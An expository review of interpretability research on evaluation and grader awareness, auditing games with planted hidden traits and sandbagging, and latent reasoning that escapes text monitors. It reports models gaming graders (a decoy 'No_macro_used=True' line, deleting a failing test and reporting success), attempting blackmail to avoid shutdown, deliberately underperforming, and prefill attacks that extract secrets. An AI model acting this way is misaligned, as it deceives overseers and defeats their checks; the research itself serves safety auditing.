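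A model may behave differently in tests even if its transcript never mentions one. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to add type hints (optional labels for the kinds of data a program uses) more often in contexts that looked like tests. They then resampled the models' reasoning until they could detect no mention of a test. The difference in type hints between test-like and ordinary contexts was still 7% in the main model and 65% in a smaller one. Reading the chain of thought would not have revealed this difference. However, because the researchers trained the habit in, it may have been an automatic response to cues in the prompt rather than awareness of being tested.

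### NLA readings of Claude Opus 4.6

In the blackmail test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to replace it and that Kyle is having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail and never wrote in its reasoning that the scenario might be a test. The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns activations into text, produced the description "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

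To measure how common such readings are, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls, and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A language model then graded every description. If at least one of the 50 indicated that the model under study recognised a test, the researchers counted the whole transcript as aware.

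The grader had to distinguish descriptions that showed awareness of a test from those that only described the material. "This is a safety evaluation context" counted as awareness, but "Indian chemistry exam format" did not, because a student might paste in an exam question. Two of the researchers labelled 186 descriptions by hand, and the grader's labels matched theirs on 97%. This agreement shows that the grader interpreted the descriptions well, but it doesn't show that the descriptions were true of the model.

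The researchers applied the method to seven alignment evaluations, nine capability evaluations and several samples of real use. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The method also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding, 26% on the public programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% in ordinary claude.ai conversations.

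With only 50 Claude Code transcripts, the true rate for such sessions could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 13%, so a rate just above 5% is weak evidence. The 16% and 26% rates are more convincing. On SWE-bench Verified, some descriptions named the benchmark, so the model may have recognised well-known problems, which would be less worrying than suspecting a test of its honesty.

### Checking the readings

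Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should strengthen or weaken that belief and checked whether the readings changed accordingly. One such check compared readings between evaluations and real use.

In another experiment, the researchers made a steering vector by subtracting the model's activations on a control prompt from those on a prompt stating that the model was being tested. They then added this vector to the model's activations at every layer, or subtracted it, while the model completed six evaluations. On all six, adding the vector increased the share of transcripts flagged as aware, and subtracting it reduced the share. This held even for exam-style questions on which the model never wrote about a test. However, the vector was also present at the layer the NLA reads, so some of the change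 may come from the NLA describing the vector.

In the last check, which changed only the text, Claude rewrote the user prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

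The blackmail test was an exception to the general pattern, because the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model openly wrote that it suspected a test. One reason is that the researchers sampled so few tokens. If the NLA would flag a fraction $q$ of the tokens in a response, and the researchers sample $n$ of them, the chance of flagging the transcript is approximately

$$P(\text{flagged}) = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

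Suppose a model considers whether it is being tested for 20 tokens in a response of 4,000. Then $q$ is 0.5%, and a sample of 50 tokens has a 22% chance of including at least one of those 20, while a sample of 100 has a 39% chance. But a larger sample might not have solved the problem, because the NLA's descriptions didn't mention a test even at tokens right next to the written suspicion. The absence of any mention of a test in the descriptions is therefore weak evidence that the model suspected nothing.

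The formula also shows that the percentages depend on how many tokens the researchers sample and how much of the response the suspicion takes up, as well as on what the model believes. A rate of 20% therefore doesn't mean that the model believed it was in a test 20% of the time, or that it was 20% confident. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions.

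### Test-related words in the J-lens

The Jacobian lens (J-lens), which lists the words an activation tends to make a model output, can also reveal awareness of a test. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applied it to Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model was reading the emails in the blackmail test and had not yet written anything. The lens listed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, "leverage" when the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" when it read about its own shutdown.

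To check whether recognising the test affected the model's behaviour, the researchers listed 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". They removed the corresponding J-lens vectors from the middle layers at every token and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

| | Intact model | Test-related words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
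| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

The fall from 71% to 3% is partly expected, because removing the vector for "fake" or "testing" makes those words harder to write. The blackmail result is more informative, since none of the 28 words refers to blackmail. In most runs the altered model still refused, often writing that blackmail was wrong regardless of its situation. Recognising the test therefore explains only part of the model's good behaviour, but a developer who tested only the unaltered model would have seen no blackmail.

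For a more systematic measure, the researchers reduced the J-lens reading at each token to a single score:

$$s = \underset{\text{middle layers}}{\text{average}}\left[\frac{1}{2}\sum_{w \in T}\log p(w) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{w \in C}\log p(w)\right]$$

Here $p(w)$ is the probability the J-lens gives to word $w$, $T$ contains the test-related words "fictional" and "simulation", and $C$ contains 100 unrelated everyday words such as "recipe" and "guitar". The score is high when the words in $T$ are much more probable than those in $C$.

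The researchers compared this score with NLA readings at the start of Opus 4.6's turns in safety audits. The NLA had flagged 198 of roughly 94,000 positions. A flagged position had a higher J-lens score than an unflagged one 85% of the time. The two methods therefore detect something in common, though neither can be treated as ground truth for the other.

The score also did reasonably well on the checks from the NLA study. Steering moved it in the expected direction on all six evaluations. More realistic prompts lowered it on all 11, with statistically significant drops on eight. It was higher on 12 of the 16 evaluations than in Claude Code sessions, and on 10 than in claude.ai conversations. The blackmail test had one of the four highest scores, so the J-lens did not have the NLA's difficulty with that test.

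Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a word such as "fictional" can be active for reasons other than suspicion of a test. It might appear in a conversation about novels, for instance. In a separate experiment, "fictional" also ranked high in Sonnet 4.5 when it was told to play a character such as a demon or a poet. A high score may therefore mean only that the model is treating something as make-believe. The researchers suggest using more words and having a language model filter out such cases.

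### Readings from later system cards

In April 2026, Anthropic published similar measurements for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic used an automated audit, in which another model plays the user and tries to provoke bad behaviour. After excluding transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned evaluation or monitoring, it ran the NLA's verbaliser at the start of each of Mythos Preview's turns. It found awareness of a test in 7.6% of turns, mostly without the model writing it down, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. In real Claude Code sessions, it found awareness in 7 of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%.

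In one audit scenario, the model acted as an assistant at a credit union. It inferred that a customer might be suicidal from their remarks, and gently suggested a crisis line. Its written reasoning treated the customer as a real person in distress, but the verbaliser's description included the phrase "AI safety test scenario". The model responded well, but we can't tell from the transcript alone whether it would have been as careful with a customer it believed was real.

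Ordinary coding sessions rarely involve anything so serious, which weakens the comparison with Claude Code. Anthropic acknowledges that unfounded suspicion might be more common in real conversations with higher stakes.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, compares three ways of measuring awareness on the same audit transcripts. Anthropic sampled 300 tokens from the model's turns in each transcript and calculated the share that the NLA described in terms of a test. This is less arbitrary than deciding that a transcript shows awareness because of a single token. Anthropic also applied three probes to the same tokens. Finally, it asked the model to rate from 0 to 1 how likely the transcript was to come from a synthetic evaluation.

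All three measures distinguished the audits from real use, and all three were higher for scenarios that another model had rated as more suspicious, but they were only weakly correlated with each other. The measures differed most on scenarios that Anthropic had built from real Claude Code sessions. Probe scores for these scenarios were about the same as for real sessions, while the NLA scores and the model's own ratings were clearly higher. A developer who used only probes might have concluded that the scenarios were realistic enough. Anthropic suggests that the measures may capture different aspects of awareness, or that some may be noisy or biased.

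Anthropic has also tried suppressing awareness to see how behaviour changes. In an early version of Mythos Preview, it subtracted three vectors related to being tested or observed. The model wrote about tests less often, and its misaligned behaviour increased moderately. Most of the increase came from the model cooperating with users' harmful requests, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The altered model still misbehaved less than the unaltered Opus 4.6.

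The result for Mythos 5 was less clear, though Anthropic used a steering strength ten times lower. Only one of the three vectors both reduced written awareness and increased misaligned behaviour significantly. It came from prompts about agents that behave differently when someone is watching. Anthropic also tried five control vectors with no relevant meaning, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and one leaving it. Their effects on misaligned behaviour were comparable to or smaller than that of the watching vector. Some of the increase may therefore come from disturbing the model in any way, which could also be true of the J-lens experiment on blackmail.

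A vector can also represent more than the concept it is named for. One of the three vectors contrasted an AI being tested with an AI having a conversation. Anthropic cites work by Aranguri and Bloom suggesting that this vector may also make a model friendlier and more conversational, and found some support for this in its own experiments.

In the transcripts that changed most, Mythos 5 often wrote in its chain of thought that there was a problem, then went ahead anyway or left the problem out of its answer. Anthropic takes this as a sign that test awareness may help the model act on its concerns more than it helps the model notice them. If so, seeing the model raise the right concerns in its chain of thought is not enough to show that it would act on them in real use.

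Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had significant rates of awareness that it did not always verbalise. Claude Sonnet 5, another model from June 2026, wrote significantly more often than its predecessors about being tested. Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguished evaluations from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

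More realistic tests may not fully solve the problem, because some situations are suspicious in themselves. In one audit of Mythos 5, a user asked a purchasing assistant to buy weapons-grade nuclear material. If the model would be equally suspicious of such a request in real life, its suspicion in the test would distort the result less. Anthropic can't check whether it would be, because it lacks real transcripts with comparable stakes.

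### Awareness of graders

A model may also recognise that a grader will score its work. This matters especially during training, when the scores shape its future behaviour. A model that works out what the grader rewards could learn habits that it shows only when it expects to be graded, or learn to satisfy the grader without doing the task properly.

Anthropic found an example in the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The instructions for one task prohibited macros, Python and scripts, but the model wrote a script that relied on macros. It began the script with the line "No_macro_used=True", which had no effect. The verbaliser's descriptions at this line included "compliance marker" and "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics", although the model's text never mentioned a grader. A careful reader might have found the line suspicious without these descriptions, but they also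 suggest that it was meant to mislead a grader checking the code.

In another training task, the same model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbaliser's descriptions included "worry about 'penalized for deleting tests'", and about a tenth of them referred to a grader. The prompt had said that the model would receive a reward for passing tests, so it's not surprising that the model represented a grader. Sparse autoencoder features indicated that the model represented its action as breaking a rule, but none indicated awareness of a grader. Anthropic did not test whether thinking about a grader caused the model's behaviour in either case.

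Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did run such a test on Opus 4.6, in a simpler setting. The user asked for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it almost always gave an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. According to the NLA's descriptions, even numbers earned a reward and the situation might be an alignment test. The descriptions also suggested that the model was still considering both odd and even answers.

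The researchers edited the description at the end of the formula so that even numbers earned a penalty instead of a reward. They then steered the model at that one token, using the same method as for the carrot couplet. To reduce noise, they averaged the steering vectors from five descriptions, and they repeated the procedure ten times. The model gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

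Unlike in the couplet experiment, the edit changed only what the model would be rewarded for, and the model's choice changed to match. The steering therefore probably affected something the model used to choose its answer. However, the formula was in the prompt, so the experiment shows that the NLA can reveal how a model uses a reward it has been told about, but not whether the NLA can detect a reward the model has inferred.

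Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that whether the model answers with an even number depends on small details of the prompt, the size of the reward and slight numerical differences in the computation. The effect did not replicate on Anthropic's public API, which outside developers use to access the model. An automated investigator given only J-lens readings of a similar transcript found the word "reward", but only weak evidence that the model suspected a test.

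Anthropic studied grader awareness on a larger scale in a version of Mythos 5 that differed from the final one. It ran the NLA on 50 tokens from each coding transcript, and a language model judged the descriptions in context. Awareness counted as "nominal" if the model merely represented that a grader existed, and "exploitative" if the model was considering how the grader would interpret its actions. Most awareness was nominal. The exploitative kind occurred almost entirely in training tasks that Anthropic had classified as high-risk for grader exploitation.

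As a check on the NLA, Anthropic measured how closely each activation $h$ pointed in the direction of a vector $v$ that represented being graded:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{(h - \bar h)\cdot v}{\lVert h - \bar h\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The average activation is $\bar h$, and $v$ comes from comparing prompts about writing code with and without a grader. Similarity was higher in the high-risk tasks and, within those tasks, in the transcripts the NLA had flagged. Both nominal and exploitative awareness became more common as training continued. A monitor that read the chain of thought also found more signs over time, but flagged far fewer transcripts than the NLA.

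Anthropic then steered the model away from grader awareness in a sample of the high-risk tasks. The model became less likely to present minor decisions as judgement calls, draw attention to its own good conduct, or declare that it had followed the user's instructions. Its reward for its behaviour also fell, which suggests that graders had encouraged these habits. The code seemed to change little, though Anthropic did not measure this.

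Grader awareness was low in real coding sessions, so some habits that training rewards may be weaker in real use. But awareness is not the only cause of these habits, because when Anthropic rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits became less common while NLA-measured awareness fell only modestly. Anthropic saw no large increase in serious misbehaviour when it suppressed grader awareness. It did not try strengthening the awareness, which would have tested more directly whether thinking about a grader makes a model exploit it.

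### Would it be enough to ask?

Asking a model whether it thinks a transcript is a test is much simpler than training an NLA. In the audits of Mythos 5, the model's own ratings passed the same basic checks as the probes and the NLA. These results give no clear reason to prefer the probes or the NLA for ranking scenarios by how realistic they seem.

However, asking a model whether a transcript is a test can itself make the model suspect that it is. Anthropic let Mythos 5 reason at length before giving its rating, and acknowledges that the model may have concluded only then that the transcript was a test. To interpret the test, we need to know whether the model suspected anything while it was choosing what to do. NLA and J-lens readings come from that point in the transcript, though a verbaliser may also add its own inferences.

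The other problem is that a model that conceals its aims could also conceal that it has recognised a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that an NLA might still reveal the recognition, because its training rewards descriptions that capture as much of the activation as possible. The evaluation experiments did not test this, since they did not involve a model known to be lying about its awareness.

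An honest answer from the model or an accurate reading of its activations can show that it suspected a test, but not whether the suspicion affected its behaviour. In one test, the researchers began Mythos 5's reply with part of a fictitious manual for a security breach. The model continued briefly, then admitted that it had produced harmful content and refused to go on. Its text never mentioned a test, but one NLA description read "I think you're testing how I respond to a request for malware instructions". Anthropic could not tell whether this suspicion contributed to the refusal. To find out, it would have to suppress the suspicion in the same transcript and see whether the model still refused.

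## Tests on models with a known secret

Researchers know the hidden trait of a model organism, whereas they can't know for certain whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test. In an auditing game, they withhold the trait from an investigator, hand over the model with a set of tools, and count how often the investigator finds the trait.

An investigator might find the trait just by talking to the model, so finding it doesn't by itself show that an interpretability method works. Researchers therefore compare white-box tools, which use the model's activations or weights, with black-box tools, which use only its inputs and outputs. They usually train the model not to confess when asked. Measuring false alarms also requires harmless models, which many auditing games leave out.

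### A model that exploits its graders

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues introduced one of the best-known model organisms. Its hidden aim is to please reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a version based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained in two stages. The first stage used synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper that lists 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. In the second stage, the model learned to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

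An investigator who asks the model for an omelette recipe can discover that it adds chocolate. It is harder to work out that this quirk and dozens of others have the same cause.

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues had an AI agent play the game. The agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) helped only if its training data included the synthetic documents, so it may have worked mainly as a way to search for incriminating training text.

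Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game in 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator. They chose this model because it had no information about the original study. They gave it different combinations of conversation, an SAE, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and a search tool for the training data. This time, they trained the SAE and the NLA only on generic text. But the NLA started as a copy of the model organism, so its weights already contained some information about the invented paper.

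To win, the investigator's report had to show that the model knew its quirks exploited documented biases of reward models. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using a rubric that the researchers had adjusted until Claude's verdicts matched their own on 22 reports.

Anthropic reports that investigators without access to the training data won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the investigator got the model to show a quirk, ran the NLA on the response and found a description such as "known reward model biases". NLAs did not significantly increase the number of quirks found. The SAE did not reliably raise the win rate. It had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for exploiting reward models.

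NLAs also helped investigators who could search all the training data, but added nothing for those who could search only the pretraining data. That second group did well with plain search, since they could find the synthetic documents almost immediately with a query such as "reward model". Investigators with all the data did worse because they mostly searched the data from later training. A naturally misaligned model might have no such documents to find, so the result for investigators without training data matters most.

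That result depended on reading the right layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual quirks but not reward models. Investigators of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to read. They could repeat the audit, and at a 13% win rate, ten independent attempts would include at least one success about 75% of the time. But they would still have to recognise the correct report.

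*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the Jacobian lens (J-lens) produced the words "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to appease biased reward models. These words match the planted aim, as did those the lens produced for the model trained to write malicious code. Such words are easier to pick out of a list when the reader already knows the secret.

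### Getting a model to reveal its secret

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compared white-box and black-box methods on three kinds of model. Two were the secret-word and encoded-instruction models that Karvonen and colleagues later used to test activation oracles. The third gave advice suited to a user of one gender but denied knowing the user's gender. For each kind, a smaller language model tried to guess the secret from a single exchange and the output of one method.

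The best black-box methods were simple. In a prefill attack, the researchers began the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let it continue. They also had the model write the user's next message, because they thought its secrecy training applied mainly to its own replies. Both methods revealed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. The logit lens and SAEs also helped, but less.

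Almost no method worked on the secret-word models when the researchers asked about the secret directly. Training had strongly suppressed the English word, and prefill attacks worked better when the researchers asked for it in another language. For white-box methods, the problem was that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the word may be missing from the activations that a lens or an SAE reads.

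When the models were answering ordinary requests, white-box readings usually improved the guesses. The same readings from the original models, before they were trained to keep a secret, generally did not, so the useful information came from the planted secret.

### A larger comparison

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built the 56 models in *AuditBench* from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They gave each model one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations, and others from documents describing it. The researchers then used either a milder or a stronger method to train each model not to confess when questioned.

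Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation, and one correct guess counted as success. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best additions were all black-box tools in which another model wrote a varied set of prompts:

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
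| Varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Varied conversations in which the model writes the user's part | 53.2% |
| Varied openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped mainly on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, raising the average success rate on those models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by almost four percentage points. Steering towards honesty was especially harmful because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which the investigator then pursued.

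The black-box tools had an advantage in this comparison because another model did much of the work needed to use them well. Without that help, black-box sampling tools did no better than ordinary conversation. White-box tools could also give an investigator useful clues. When Haiku 4.5 investigated one model that opposed AI regulation, it found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts without extra tools, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle. With two of the black-box tools, it found the behaviour in 15.

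Sometimes the investigator had the right evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE returned features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and puzzles instead of checking for this kind of cheating. An experienced human might have made the connection, so a low success rate doesn't necessarily mean the reading lacked the information.

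### Detecting deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. If a model hides a dangerous ability this way, its developer may release it with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game on detecting sandbagging that the UK's AI Security Institute published in December 2025.

A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to decide which were sandbagging and on which tests. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging, and both were based on Llama 3.3 70B. Cedar imitated the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B on many tests unless its prompt began with a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and it stopped doing so when the indentation of its tool descriptions was changed.

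The other three models were harmless, but the red team made them look suspicious. Baobab, like Oak, overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions. Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked like a larger model performing badly.

The blue team first had 160 person-hours to investigate the models without training them. It classified only Oak correctly, put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three harmless models, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". After another 80 person-hours in which it could train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, identifying Cedar as sandbagging and Maple as harmless, but it no longer flagged Oak.

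Taylor and colleagues assessed ten methods, including some that the blue team had not used:

| Method | Tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | During the game | Missed Cedar and cast suspicion on harmless models |
| Prompting for better performance | During the game | Often helped harmless models as much |
| Having the model write the user's part | During and after | Unreliable |
| Deception probes | During the game | Pointed to Cedar, but gave false alarms |
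| Sandbagging probes | After the game | About as useful as deception probes |
| Adding noise to the model's weights | After the game | Sometimes restored performance, but with false alarms |
| SAEs | After the game | Some suspicious features, of uncertain value |
| Training on one correct answer to the same test | During and after | Restored both sandbaggers' performance, with some false alarms |
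| Training on a different test | During and after | Worked on Cedar but not Oak |
| Training the model not to refuse | During and after | No improvement |

Deception probes were arguably the best method in the first phase. They gave Cedar high scores on many tests, and later analysis showed that these scores fell when Cedar received its password. But double negatives and repeated options also set off the probes. The blue team could not separate these false alarms from real deception, and it did not trust the probes enough to act on the correct signal from Cedar. On Oak, the probes failed altogether.

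Training on a single correct answer was the most effective method. It raised Cedar's scores above the level that the password unlocked. The blue team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking challenges, but in a later test the training raised Oak's score on them by about 35 percentage points. But it also raised Baobab's score on graduate-level science questions by 10 points, so Taylor and colleagues consider it more useful for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. The method also doesn't show why the model underperformed.

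Five models and one blue team are too few to estimate detection rates reliably. The red team trained Cedar and Oak to imitate a weaker model directly, so these models may not have internally represented their behaviour as deliberate. A model that reasoned its way to sandbagging might be easier to detect with a probe, or it might be better at resisting detection.

Anthropic's audit methods did better in an easier test. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a human working with an automated agent found three models that were trying to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag either of two harmless models. The researchers had not trained the three sabotaging models to hide what they were doing.

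### Are planted traits easier to read?

Training on a narrow set of examples can leave traces that ordinary training would not. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared 33 model organisms with the original models. They ran both versions on unrelated text and averaged the difference between their activations:

$$\delta = \text{average}\,(h_{\text{organism}} - h_{\text{original}})$$

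Reading $\delta$ with a lens or steering with it revealed what the narrow training had been about. An automated investigator given these results did significantly better than one using only black-box methods. Minder and colleagues expect the more varied data of ordinary training to leave much weaker and more scattered traces, and recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the narrow training data. In an earlier draft by Cywiński and colleagues, white-box methods worked unrealistically well on the secret-word models because the training data contained no unrelated conversations.

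In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested more systematically how training affects interpretability results. They used seven methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in models with about a billion parameters. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the J-lens still gave very different results depending on the method used to plant the quirk.

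No training method consistently produced the models whose quirks were easiest to read. Quirks were often harder to read when researchers worked them into the developer's original training data instead of adding them afterwards. They were generally much harder to read in a model that had learned them by imitating another model. The results under these more realistic conditions suggest that many earlier tests were too easy, though the models were very small.

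Narrow training can also make a trait harder to read by damaging the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 existing model organisms with a method that did less harm to their general abilities. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose abilities recovered most. This is a correlation, so the recovered abilities may not have caused the improvement.

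The relationship also varied when Wang and colleagues planted medical biases in Llama 3.1 8B. The J-lens showed more bias-related words in race-biased models that had better medical knowledge, but fewer in gender-biased models that were better at conversation. No single correction factor would therefore convert a score on planted traits into an estimate for natural ones.

### A secret is not a chain of reasoning

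In most of these games, the investigator has to find a fact or habit that stays the same across conversations. That favours black-box methods, because the investigator can try hundreds of prompts until one reveals it. A hidden step in a particular answer may occur only once, and the model's explanation of it can be wrong, as in the 36 + 59 example.

*Pando* (2026), a benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, comes closer to testing whether a method can recover a computation. Its 720 models make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following hidden rules that check up to four of ten pieces of information. Some models explain their decisions truthfully, some falsely and some not at all. The investigator has to predict a model's decisions in new cases. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box method (one with access to the model's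 internals). Most white-box methods failed to add useful information.

A reading can also reveal only part of a decision. Wang and colleagues trained some of their medical models to choose lower doses for Asian patients. On the same question, the J-lens showed words for the patient's race in two of these models, but it showed "minimal" and "minimizing" in only one. The reading from the other model revealed that it had registered the patient's race, but not what it did with that information.

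## Models that reason in vectors instead of text

An ordinary transformer can carry a result from a late layer back to its first layer only by writing a token. Latent reasoning models can pass vectors back instead, so they can work through many steps without writing them out. Following those steps requires interpreting the vectors.

### Three designs

After each forward pass, an ordinary model uses its final activation $h_t$ to pick a token, then looks up that token's input vector in a table $E$:

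$$x_{t+1} = E[\text{token}]$$

Choosing a token discards almost everything in the activation. In GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, an activation has 768 numbers, but choosing one token from the vocabulary of about 50,000 conveys at most 16 bits.

Coconut, a design by Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, skips the choice and feeds the activation straight back in:

$$x_{t+1} = h_t$$

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) describes how models reason in vectors in practice. A special token starts the latent phase, the model runs a fixed number of passes, and a second special token switches it back to text for the answer. Training starts from written solutions. Each stage replaces one more written step with a vector, until no written steps remain.

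CODI, by Shen, Yan and colleagues, uses the same feedback but sends each activation through a small two-layer network first. Its training is different. One model learns to answer in two ways, either after writing out a solution or after a short series of vectors, usually six. A third part of the training makes the activation from which the model produces its answer as similar as possible in the two cases:

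$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}} = \sum_i \left| h_i^{\text{written}} - h_i^{\text{latent}} \right|$$

The vectors therefore have to affect the answer in much the same way as the written steps would, but training does not assign any step to a particular vector.

In recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, the model runs the same block of layers several times before it picks a token. If $F$ is the block and $e$ is the output of the layers before it, each loop computes

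$$s_{r+1} = F(s_r, e)$$

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues built a model of this kind with two layers before the block, four in it and two after it. With 32 loops, each token goes through 132 layers, although the model stores the weights of only eight. Users can choose the number of loops when they run the model. Scores on a test of everyday knowledge stopped improving after about eight loops, while maths and programming scores benefited from more. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, has a simpler design that runs all 22 of its layers twice.

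### What disappears from view

Coconut and CODI replace all the written reasoning steps with vectors. The only text left is the question and the answer, so a monitor that reads text can't check the reasoning in between.

Recurrent depth removes less of the written reasoning. A looped model still produces one token at a time and can write a chain of thought, although Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, describes the final answer as its only text. The text loses only the reasoning that the extra loops let the model finish before the next token. In this respect, looping has much the same effect as adding layers.

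Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a measure for comparing such designs. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step, such as a written token. Counting layers gives a rough version of it:

| Model | Layers in a row without text |
|---|---|
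| GPT-2 Small, ordinary | 12 |
| GPT-2 Small with six Coconut or CODI vectors | about 84 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 44 |
| Geiping and colleagues' model with 32 loops | 132 |

The figures for the two looped models assume that a late loop can't pass its results to an early loop at the next token. Whether that holds depends on how the model stores the internal states that later tokens attend to. Suppose a model runs ten loops per token but stores the states of only five to save memory. Loop 6 then overwrites the states from loop 1, and loop 1 reads loop 6's states at the next token. A late result has now reached an early loop without passing through the text, so the hidden chain can grow with every token, even if the tokens are filler. Geiping and colleagues describe a scheme like this and acknowledge that it makes the computation deeper than the number of loops. Nanbeige's developers also tried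 sharing storage between loops, but the model performed worse and they released a version without it.

### Reading CODI's vectors

In one experiment, researchers trained a CODI model based on Llama 3.2 1B and gave it 1,000 short maths problems with known intermediate values. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 more members, then every member recruits 2 people. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens showed the first value, 8, at the third vector and the second value, 16, at the fifth. Most of the other words it returned had low probability and were hard to interpret.

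To test whether the model used these values, the researchers overwrote one vector at a time with an average taken from other problems. Accuracy did not change when the other problems had the same intermediate value, but it fell noticeably when they had a different value and the overwritten vector was the third or fifth. The researchers then inserted a different second value to see whether the answer changed to match. In the example, replacing 16 with 20 should change the answer from 24 to 28. The model gave the predicted answer much more often than after a random replacement, though the rate was still not very high. The original numbers were still in the prompt, and the model could work out part of the answer from them.

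Another test removed the specific numbers from the prompt's activations, after which the model almost never answered correctly. Restoring the latent vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% normally, so much of the calculation also depends on the prompt. Vectors from different problems with the same intermediate values worked as well as the originals, so the vectors carry the intermediate values and little else that the model needs.

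### Are the vectors necessary?

Hao and colleagues suggested that Coconut explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, which is hard to do in written text. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested whether the vectors contributed to the answer at all. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B, each with six vectors, and checked whether the answer changed when they ended the latent phase early.

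On two sets of logic puzzles, models that reasoned in vectors rarely needed any of them to reach the same answer, while models that reasoned in text needed 47–98% of their written steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe then used the same data to train models to answer in three ways: directly, after reasoning in text, or after reasoning in vectors. The advantage of vectors over answering directly disappeared for Coconut and was at most 0.4 percentage points for CODI. Most of the benefit reported for these puzzles evidently came from training on written solutions. The models may still search for the answer while reading the puzzle, but they don't need the latent vectors to do so.

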